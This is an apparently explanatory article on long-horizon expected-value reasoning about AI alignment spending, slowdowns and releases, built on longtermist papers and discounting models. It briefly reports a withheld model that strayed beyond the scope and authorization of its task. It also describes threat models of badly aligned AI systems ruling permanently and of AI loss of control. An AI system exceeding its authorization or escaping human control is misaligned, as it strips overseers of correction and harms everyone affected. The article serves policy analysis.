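# Expected-value reasoning over thousand-year horizons in decisions about AI alignment

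## What a thousand-year expected-value calculation is

An expected-value calculation compares actions whose results are uncertain. For each action, it multiplies the value assigned to each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adds the products. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) explains the idea with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 and a 99% chance of winning nothing has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 + 0.99 × £0 = £3. Someone who bought a great many such tickets would win about £3 per ticket on average, so by this standard the ticket is worth buying at £2 but not at £4.

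Most expected-value calculations in business and public policy cover years or decades. Some philosophers extend them to a thousand years or much longer. When they apply these longer calculations to artificial intelligence, they usually find that a very small reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe has a higher expected value than almost any benefit to people alive today.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These aims can conflict, since a system that perfectly obeys a malicious user does what its user intends but not what is good for people. Everyday usage combines these aims. For example, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* explains alignment as whether a system matches humans' intentions and values. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally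 permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Permanence matters more than the death toll, so permanent bad rule by AI systems would count even if nobody died, while a war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

### The decisions at stake

Three present-day choices serve as test cases for the calculation: how much to spend on alignment research, whether to slow AI development, and whether to release a powerful system at a known risk.

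Governments, charitable funders and AI companies decide how much to spend, and they often commit staff time as much as money. Employees working on safety, security and alignment are not building the next product. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was moving technical employees to such projects, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

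Alongside those moves, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He advocates slowing down but still sees drawbacks to delay, and he rejects a full stop on the grounds that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

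OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced the release decision in September 2026. It held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within the scope and authorization it had for a task. CBS News quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between wanting a model that stays within bounds and wanting one that does not turn lazy when a task meets friction.

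The reasons in these news accounts are near-term and concern safeguards and competitors. A thousand-year calculation would add another consideration to all three decisions, which could weigh very heavily if a badly aligned system has any chance of permanently ruining the future.

### What "a thousand years" can mean

The horizon of a calculation is the period of future time over which it counts effects. Writers on the subject often mention a thousand years, but not always as a horizon.

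A thousand years can be a cut-off, where the person doing the calculation adds up effects until about the year 3026 and ignores any later ones.

It can also be a boundary, the date at which the "far future" begins. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, defines the far future as everything more than 1,000 years from the present. His working example is a grant that raises the chance of humanity surviving that first millennium, and the benefits that he adds up all come afterwards, for as long as the universe can support intelligent life. Greaves and MacAskill, in the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put their boundary "a surprisingly long time from now (say, 100 or even 1000 years)". They are defending strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important present decisions, and they use separate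 letters for the boundary, *t*, and for the end of the count, *T*. The difference in expected value between two actions is then

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL

where ΔS is the average yearly difference between the actions before the boundary and ΔL is the average yearly difference after it.

Finally, a thousand years can be the period that a forecasting question covers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their median forecasts. The sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 20%. For severe harm to humanity from AI at some point in the next thousand years, the sceptical group gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The longer question also covered a wider set of outcomes, including major declines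 in population and very low well-being. Its answers give the probability that such harm occurs within the period, not how long the effects would last or how many years of effects anyone should count.

An example about grants shows what goes wrong when people confuse these meanings. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants would cut the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, though no one has measured this. They also suppose that ten billion people live in each century.

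If humanity would otherwise survive the next thousand years, 100 billion people will live in that period. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, then saves a million lives in expectation. If that takes £1 billion, each £10,000 saves ten lives. The best present-day health charities save roughly four lives per £10,000, according to a figure that Greaves and colleagues take from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The AI grant saves somewhat more, but the health charities would save more if the 0.001% were three times too high.

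A thousand years can also be a boundary, with the sum continuing past it. Greaves and colleagues give humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, which makes 100 trillion expected people. The same £10,000 then saves 10,000 lives. Leaving out everybody born before the boundary barely changes that figure, whereas stopping the sum at a thousand years removes 99.9% of the benefit. In the expression above, a reader who mistakes the boundary for the horizon sets both *t* and *T* to 1,000, which makes the whole long-run term zero.

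Greaves and MacAskill claim that far-future effects usually decide the comparison, but they keep the short-run term in their expression and use short-run effects as tie-breakers. *Against longtermism* (2020), a critical essay, misreads strong longtermism as the doctrine that one should simply ignore the consequences of one's actions in the first 100 to 1,000 years. The misreading is partly due to the 2019 draft, where Greaves and MacAskill write that an evaluator can often ignore those effects "in the first instance".

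Using a thousand-year forecast can introduce another error. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that even some sceptics in the study see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". This summary is fair but easy to misuse. Suppose the £1 billion removes one part in 120 of the risk from AI. On the sceptics' figure for 2100, that is one part in 120 of 0.12%, or 0.001%, the number in the example. Using their thousand-year figure of 30% instead gives 0.25%, which is 250 times as large, so the £10,000 grant appears to save 2,500 lives even with the cut-off in place, though the grant itself is no more effective. The sceptics spread their 30% fairly evenly over ten centuries, and there is little reason to think that research done now would remove the same fraction of a danger that arises in 2700 from machines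 nobody has designed.

Careful authors also apply estimates for one period to another, though they tend to say so. In the notes to the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney takes estimates of how far spending could reduce extinction risk, including one for biotechnology that covers the next century, and uses them as a rough check on the chance of surviving the next thousand years. He notes that this ignores two effects that work in opposite directions. Safety gained this century may also lower the risk in later ones, and humanity may survive this century but still die out before the thousand years are up. The mismatch is minor for his purposes, because the estimates he compares, for what $1 million can achieve, already differ by a factor of more than a million.

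### Why AI attracts such long calculations

For most policies, the years after the first century or so add almost nothing to the expected value, because effects like those of a new road or a tax cut fade or get lost among thousands of other causes. The total becomes enormous only when an action determines which of several lasting conditions comes about.

Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that rolls around a windy green until it drops into a hole and stays there. They use the term "persistent states" for conditions that the world tends to remain in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Survival is also persistent, but less so. If AI could cause extinction, the value of preventing it includes the value of every later year in which humanity survives as a result.

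Asteroids and pandemics can also cause extinction, but these authors consider AI different because it could also lead to a permanent outcome that leaves people alive. AI systems may come to make important decisions for individuals and governments, and a system can outlast any particular piece of hardware because people can copy its code to another machine. AI systems with bad goals could then stay in charge indefinitely. This is one form of lock-in, a state of the world that is very unlikely to change once reached. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition from the same year, in which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A footnote adds that outcomes where regaining control is impossible need not involve extinction but "will be locked-in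 indefinitely".

That permanence is partly a matter of definition, because a failure after which nobody can ever regain control has to last. Whether any real failure would be like that, rather than very damaging but recoverable, is an empirical question, and the thousand-year sum depends heavily on the answer.

### The general form

The calculations above all have the same structure:

Gain in expected value = Δp × (v₁ × w₁ + v₂ × w₂ + … + vₙ × wₙ)

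Here Δp is the amount by which an action changes the probability of the good outcome. For each year, *v* is how much better that year is with the good outcome than without it, and *w* is the weight the person calculating gives it. The horizon is *n* years long.

For the £1 billion grant, Δp is 0.00001. Ten billion people per century is 100 million per year, so *v* is 100 million lives. If every year gets full weight and the horizon is 1,000 years, the product is a million lives, as before. For the billion-year version, *n* is a billion and *w* is 0.001, the chance that humanity lasts that long, so the product is a billion lives.

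The weight can affect the result as much as the horizon does. If *w* shrinks by 1% a year, because the person calculating discounts later benefits or because another disaster might prevent them, a thousand years add up to only about a hundred years at full weight, and so do a billion years. The £10,000 grant then saves one life, and the health charity does more good at either horizon.

Δp is the term with the least support. Tarsney's working example uses a deliberately low figure based only on labour. He assumes that $1 million hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours of work, and that humanity will work about 10¹⁶ hours over the next thousand years. If all of that labour could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, the grant's share of the improvement is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The supposition in Greaves and colleagues comes to 10⁻⁸ per £1 million, which is about 500,000 times higher,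 ignoring the exchange rate. The two figures concern different risks and serve different purposes, but adjusting for those differences would not bring them close together.

The terms differ across the three decisions. For research spending, Δp is the change in probability that the extra money or staff produce, and the alternative is whatever else they could have been used for. A slowdown may also raise the chance of a good outcome, but it delays benefits and risks letting a less careful developer take the lead. Releasing a flawed system probably makes Δp negative, so the long-term sum counts against release, and the gains to users have to outweigh it. Suppose that a release has a 99.9% chance of bringing benefits worth 1 unit and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster means a loss of 500 units, the expected value is 0.999 − 0.5, or about +0.5, and release looks right. If we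 count ten times as many years of damage, the loss is 5,000 units and the expected value falls to about −4, even though the probability of disaster is the same.

Anyone who uses this form of calculation accepts three assumptions, which Tarsney sets out at the start of his paper. The first is that a rational person can put a precise probability on every outcome that matters. The second is that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, added up over the years. The third is that the right action is the one with the highest expected value. Tarsney adopts these assumptions partly because many people hold them and partly to separate ethical objections from empirical ones. Critics of thousand-year calculations have challenged all three.

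## The argument that the far future should dominate

The best-known argument for extending the expected-value sum far past the first century is Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism. They circulated a draft in 2019 and a much revised version in 2021, and the paper later became a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

The argument has three premises. The expected number of future people is vast, some actions available now would affect the far future, and a benefit counts the same whenever it occurs. If all three hold, the best available act for the far future should do much more expected good than the best available act for the near future.

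### What the argument is meant to prove

In the 2021 version, the far future begins about 100 years after the decision. *Axiological* strong longtermism, a claim about how good our options are, holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. "Good" means expected good, given what the decision-maker knows, compared with wasting the money or time. *Deontic* strong longtermism holds that people ought to choose an option of this kind in those decisions.

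To prove the first claim, Greaves and MacAskill compare the most good that any option can do in the near future with the most good that any option can do in the far future without net harm in the near future. Suppose the first is 1 unit and the second is 100. An option within 10% of the best overall must then be worth at least 90 units. At most 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 89 come from the far future. The proof is easy once the second number is many times the first, and Greaves and MacAskill spend most of the paper arguing that it is.

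For the near-term number they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

### How many people are still to come

*Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for over 200,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on this record, that we would last at least another 87,000 years if natural hazards were the only threat. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

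Much larger totals become possible if people settle space or if conscious beings can run on computers, which Greaves and MacAskill call digital sentience. They take six scenarios from Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
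| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

With a range this wide, the largest scenario makes up nearly all of the expected total. Suppose the Earth scenario in the first row has a 99.99% chance and the Milky Way without digital life has the remaining 0.01%. The Milky Way scenario contributes 10³² expected lives and the Earth scenario contributes 10¹⁴, so the near-certain scenario supplies about one part in a billion billion of the total. If the Milky Way scenario were a million times less likely, it would still contribute 10²⁶. Pessimism about survival matters little by comparison, since a 50% chance that there are no future people only halves the total.

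Newberry estimates the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Milky Way scenario would yield by itself. They recognize that the whole case would then depend on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with a "low" estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital life.

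### Dates and influence

These totals would be much smaller if later lives counted for less. Greaves and colleagues defend equal weight with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. They think we should clearly save the two. A pound in ten years is worth less than a pound now because people expect to be richer by then, but pain does not become milder because it happens later. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument, and concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat it.

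A more practical doubt about the premise of influence is that most effects of our actions fade, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for many decisions, but not for those that help determine which persistent state the world settles into.

Besides extinction, Greaves and MacAskill give two examples that involve AI. In one, badly aligned AI systems rule permanently. In the other, an authoritarian state is the first to develop AI far more capable than people and uses it to dominate the world. Its ruler eventually hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology. Technical work on making AI obey its developers guards against badly aligned systems but could also help the dictator, which is why Greaves and MacAskill list policy work alongside it.

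In both examples the future may still contain enormous numbers of people or other conscious beings, so the argument can also appeal to people who hold a person-affecting view. On that view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so extinction deprives the unborn of nothing. Many who hold it can still agree that a large future population should live well under good rulers rather than badly under bad ones. Greaves and MacAskill admit that this conclusion does not follow on stricter versions of the view, which rule out comparing outcomes with different people in them, but they reject those versions as implausible.

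### The AI estimate

The 0.001% cut in risk in the grant example comes from the 2019 draft by Greaves and MacAskill, who simply assume it and add that "one could debate these numbers".

The 2021 version derives the same 0.001% by multiplying two other figures. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

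Some evidence supports the 0.1% figure. The median estimate was 5% in both a survey of 352 leading AI researchers and a survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had a median estimate of 0.12% by 2100.

They cite nothing for the 1% and acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They report that the only major foundation focused on the subject was then spending under $30 million a year. A billion dollars was more than thirty years of that budget, so nobody had seen what spending that much could achieve. The product of the two factors also exactly matches the number the draft had supposed. That may be a coincidence of round figures, but it means the derivation adds little independent support.

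Their estimates for asteroids and pandemics show how much depends on this one number. The table gives lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100:

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids ($1.2 billion) | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics ($250 billion) | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety ($1 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

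Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. On the restricted estimate, that is far more than asteroid detection would save and slightly more than pandemic spending would, though Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose an expensive, unfocused pandemic programme. AI safety spending would save 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill say that their thesis holds even on the restricted estimate, but of these three options only AI safety supports that claim, and its evidence is the weakest.

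### The same grant at shorter horizons

With a thousand-year cut-off, the $1 billion grant saved a million lives, or 1,000 for each year counted, at $1,000 a life. With a 100-year cut-off, it saved 100,000 lives at $10,000 each. Both estimates assume that no other disaster intervenes. Bednets cost $4,000 a life, so the grant matches their cost per life with a 250-year cut-off.

Someone who accepts the 0.001% can therefore prefer the AI grant without believing anything about galaxies or digital minds. The next table, which is also arithmetic, varies the assumed effect of the $1 billion:

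| Cut in risk per $1 billion | Cost per life over 100 years | Cost per life over 1,000 years | Horizon that matches bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | 25 years |
| 0.001% | $10,000 | $1,000 | 250 years |
| 0.0001% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 2,500 years |
| 0.00001% | $1 million | $100,000 | 25,000 years |

Each time the assumed effect falls tenfold, the horizon needed to match bednets grows tenfold. Tarsney's labour-based estimate of the effect, which he meant to be low, is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per $1 billion. With that estimate, the AI grant needs a horizon of 125 million years to match bednets.

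Showing that the AI grant beats bednets is also easier than proving strong longtermism. A billion dollars of bednets saves 250,000 lives. With a thousand-year cut-off, the AI grant saves 900,000 lives after the first century, which is less than four times as many. Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires the far-future benefit to be "many times greater". At this horizon, the grant looks like a better buy than bednets, but strong longtermism's claim about our most important decisions is doubtful.

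For some decision-makers, the far future may not matter at all. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill starts from the roughly $10 million that the US government uses as the value of preventing one death. He calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. By the same reasoning, removing a 0.001% risk is worth over $10 billion to them, ten times the cost of the $1 billion grant. This counts only Americans alive today. For a donor, saving 0.001% of the eight billion people now alive means saving 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, so a donor who could save lives for less by buying bednets has to count the benefits to people in later centuries to justify the AI grant.

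The comparison favours AI in one respect, because it counts the generations who follow if humanity survives but leaves out the long-run effects of bednets, even though a child saved from malaria may have descendants too. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge the omission and say only that they think bednets are unlikely to be the best way to improve the far future. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) raise a related challenge in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, concluding that it is not "in standard population models".

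### Is the number invented?

Greaves and MacAskill raise the main objection to their own estimate, which is that their argument may be "little more than an assertion" that their subjective probabilities make the thesis true. They express both the bednet figure and the AI figure as lives per $100, although field evidence guides the first and the second comes from judgement.

Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that the thesis fails only on unreasonable estimates. They imagine someone who expects only 10¹⁴ future people, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. On those figures, AI spending would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets would. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of estimates unreasonable, though they admit that the matter is contentious and call for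 more research.

This reply is good over a million-year horizon but poor over a thousand-year one. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the 0.001% could be 4,000 times too high before bednets matched the AI grant. Over 1,000 years, it could be only four times too high. A sceptic could accept the full 0.1% chance of catastrophe, guess that $1 billion prevents 0.2% of catastrophes instead of 1%, and choose the bednets. Nothing in the evidence makes 0.2% an unreasonable guess. A defender of the AI grant therefore needs the enormous populations to have a wide margin for error in the 0.001%.

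Greaves and MacAskill also argue that ignorance about particular projects is no reason to give up on improving the far future. If no present option clearly beats bednets, a society could pay for research into which ones would, or build up a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. A critic would then have to be nearly certain that no such opportunity exists or ever will. This makes blanket pessimism harder to defend. But the argument assumes that later governments and donors will act on the research, and that research can determine how much alignment work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that may happen once or never. A thousand-year cut-off also makes waiting less attractive, because a fund that pays out in 200 years can improve only the remaining 800.

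Some defenders rely only on the size of the future. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions estimates of 10⁵⁸ future people and concludes that nearly all the expected impact of our actions falls on people not yet born. A commenter points out that a decision requires the expected value of a specific action, "estimation error included". The commenter is right, because a large future multiplies harm as well as benefit, and its size doesn't help us tell which actions will be harmful and which beneficial.

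### From what is best to what we ought to do

On many moral views, an act can have the best consequences without being a duty. Greaves and MacAskill argue that high stakes can make such an act a duty. Thornley's *Summary*, an outline of their paper, divides the principle into three conditions: some actions have much better effects than all the others, they require comparatively little sacrifice from the person who performs them, and they violate no serious moral constraint. When all three hold, we should perform one of those actions.

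One could resist the argument by denying that tiny benefits to a great many people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier makes almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, yet fighting might well be a duty. They concede in a footnote that their examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people, whereas a choice between the near and the far future might.

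Another objection is that our choices change who will be born, so the people who live in a worse future are not victims of the choice that led to it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who is born, and that governments clearly ought to fight climate change anyway.

These arguments suit research spending better than the other two test cases. Moving a charitable budget from bednets to alignment costs the donor nothing extra. Slowing AI development or withholding a model burdens users, patients and competitors as well as the decision-maker. The paper concentrates on budgets and careers, and does not argue that a duty extends to decisions that burden others in this way.

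### Minimal and expansive longtermism

People who accept every premise of the argument may still be unsure how much has to change. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish two views. *Minimal* longtermism holds that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technologies such as AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. *Expansive* longtermism holds that there are many other ways to greatly improve the far future, and that far-future effects are the main consideration in nearly all decisions by nearly everyone. On this view, that would probably stay true for decades even if the world spent more than half of its income on improving the far future.

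They think the standard argument establishes only the minimal view, which could be satisfied by redirecting less than 2% of world income and would not affect everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast. Greaves's own papers moved in this direction. The 2019 draft claims that strong longtermism holds in "a wide class of decision situations", and the 2021 version claims it only for the most important ones.

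The case for a longer list of projects is more speculative. For example, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster economic growth would shorten the dangerous period in which new technologies could destroy humanity. Greaves and Tarsney find this inconclusive. If the danger from AI depends on the values of the governments and companies that first build very advanced systems, and if those values tend to improve over time, faster growth would bring the systems too soon. They think better education and better forecasting of AI progress are more likely to help, though they cannot say by how much. If only direct work on technological risks works, they say, calling those risks the most important feature of our actions would be more informative than talking about the far future in general.

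How much money the argument can justify depends heavily on the horizon. Each further billion probably achieves less than the last, because donors tend to fund the best projects first. Over 1,000 years, the AI grant is four times as effective as bednets, so the case for more spending ends once a further billion achieves a quarter of what the first did. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the return could fall by a factor of 4,000 before the case ended. Even using totals of that size, Greaves and MacAskill say they "aren't sure" strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

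## Discount rates and the risk of other catastrophes

Greaves and MacAskill's totals give a life in the year 3000 the same weight as a life today. Economists usually give later costs and benefits less weight, and the rate at which that weight shrinks each year is called the discount rate. A rate that hardly matters over a decade can remove almost all the value from a thousand-year sum.

### Why people discount

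People give three main reasons for discounting future benefits. The first is pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. The second is growing wealth, since an extra pound does less good for richer people. The third is the chance that nobody will be alive to receive the benefit.

Economists combine time preference and growing wealth in a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

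discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, η is 1.5 and *g* is 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%. Economists often add the yearly chance of extinction to this rate.

The wealth term, η × *g*, applies to sums of money, such as the extra income in Charles Jones's models of how much AI risk to accept for faster growth. The estimates for the AI grant count lives, and a life in 2500 is not worth less because the person has a higher income. Growth also cannot continue at today's pace for 1,000 years, since 2% a year would make people 400 million times richer. The discount rate for the long-run benefits of survival therefore includes only pure time preference and the risk of extinction.

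### The weight left after a thousand years

At a yearly rate *d*, a benefit *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *d*)ᵗ. The last column of this table applies the rates to the $1 billion AI grant. If the grant cuts the risk by 0.001%, it saves 1,000 lives for each year counted at full weight.

| Yearly rate | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Value of all 1,000 years, in years at full weight | Grant's cost per life |
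|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.05 | about 10⁻¹³ | 33 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 632 | $1,600 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the grant is the better buy at any discount rate below about 0.4% a year. Economists commonly use rates of several per cent for climate policy, and at those rates bednets are the better buy however long the horizon is.

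Nobody knows the right rate, and this uncertainty gives the far future more weight than the average rate would. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.1% a year, with equal odds. After 1,000 years, the weight is 0.00005 at the higher rate and 0.37 at the lower one. An expected-value calculation has to average these weights, which gives about 0.18, the same as a constant rate of about 0.17% a year. The average of the two rates, 0.55%, would give a weight of only 0.004.

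This effective rate falls as the benefit gets further away in time, because the 1% case contributes less and less to the average. It is about 0.45% for a benefit 100 years away and 0.11% for one 10,000 years away. The economist Martin Weitzman concluded in 1998 that we should discount the far future at the lowest rate we consider possible.

His result requires the uncertain rate to persist over time. If the rate jumped at random between 1% and 0.1% each year, almost any thousand-year period would contain about 500 years of each, and the effective rate would stay near 0.55%. The result also applies better to extinction risk than to pure time preference. The chance of extinction is a fact we don't know, whereas uncertainty about δ is moral uncertainty, and philosophers disagree about whether to average moral views at all.

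### Is pure time preference defensible?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average adult's discount rate was about 33% a year. At that rate, a benefit loses 94% of its weight within ten years. Models of whole economies usually use about 5%. These rates describe how people treat their own consumption, and they partly reflect the fear of dying before the benefit arrives. They are of little help in deciding how much a stranger's life should count.

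When the benefits are lives, even modest discount rates have consequences that few people would accept. At 1% a year, one death today counts the same as 21,000 deaths in 1,000 years. At 3%, eight billion deaths in 1,000 years count for about a thousandth of one death today. Someone in the year 1026 who discounted at 1% would have cared 21,000 times less about us than about their neighbours. David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers cannot see how a date alone could make that difference.

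The better defences of discounting appeal to relationships. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and perhaps each generation may put its grandchildren before people it will never meet. Thorstad cites Harry Lloyd and Andreas Mogensen, who have explored special obligations and partiality as grounds for discounting.

Such ties could justify extra weight for the next few generations, but not a constant discount rate over a thousand years. We are no closer to people born in 2900 than to people born in 3000, yet at 1% a year the earlier group counts for 2.7 times as much. People who favor those close to them also normally give strangers some weight. Suppose everyone born more than a century from now counts for a tenth as much as people in this century. Over 1,000 years, the AI grant then saves the equivalent of 190,000 lives at about $5,300 each, slightly worse than bednets. With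 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, it still saves the equivalent of 100 million lives at $10 each. A fixed penalty for distance can therefore reverse the comparison over a thousand years but hardly matters over a million.

Another defence of discounting is that a zero rate demands too much. If all later generations count equally, the present one might have to give up much of its income for them and neglect its own poor. This is a good reason to limit what morality can require of anyone, but it doesn't show that pain in 3026 is less bad than pain now.

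Critics of longtermism may not need pure time preference. Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction also reduces the weight of later centuries, even if later people matter just as much. A risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year.

### When the risk of extinction stays the same

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, credits the basic model of this effect to three philosophers and researchers, Toby Ord, Thomas Adamczewski and Thorstad. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, and assume that neither ever changes. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

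v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which at 20% means this century's *v* plus the 4*v* expected afterwards. The gain is therefore

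f × r × v/r = f × v

If every century has the same risk and the same value, *v*, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove but less future to save, and these effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*.

*High risk, low reward* uses this result against people who believe both that extinction is likely and that preventing it has astronomical value. If the risk stays high, the first belief undermines the second. A persistently high risk also makes the choice of horizon matter less. At 20% per century, 89% of the future's expected value falls within the first ten centuries, so a thousand-year cut-off excludes little of it. At 0.1% per century, only 1% falls within that period.

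Thorstad considers several assumptions that might restore the astronomical totals. In the basic model, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk gains 0.1*v*. The gain rises to 0.5*v* if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, to 4.5*v* if value grows with the square of that number, and to 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube, which might describe settlers spreading through space in all directions. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk in every century. A 10% cut is worth 0.56*v*, and a 90% cut is worth 45*v*. These benefits are large, but far smaller than Greaves and MacAskill's totals.

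The AI grant can still save lives at a lower cost than bednets under this argument. If AI contributes *b* to a total risk of *r*, and *v* is the number of lives per century, removing a fraction *f* of the AI risk this century gains *f* × *v* × *b*/*r* lives. With Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI (*b* = 0.1%, *f* = 1%), ten billion lives per century and a total risk of 20%, the grant saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, half what it costs to save a life with bednets.

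The grant is even more cost-effective under more pessimistic estimates of risk. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, so AI makes up 60% of the total. If $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, it saves 60 million lives at about $17 each. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be so cost-effective that benefits to people alive today would justify them.

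Strong longtermism is harder to defend on these assumptions. Of the 500,000 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's case, 400,000 come after the first century. Those 400,000 lives are only 1.6 times the number that bednets would save, but their argument requires them to be many times that number.

### The time of perils

The totals become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea, arguing that technology gives a civilisation the power to destroy itself before it learns to control it.

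Suppose that the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries, including this one, and *s* per century afterwards. In Thorstad's model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it never exceeds *v*. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. Suppose the dangerous period is this century alone, with a risk of 20%, and the risk in each later century is 0.01%. A safe future is then worth 9,999*v*, and removing all of this century's risk gains about 2,000*v* instead of *v*.

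Both the length of the dangerous period and the later level of risk matter. The next table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, again starting from 20%:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
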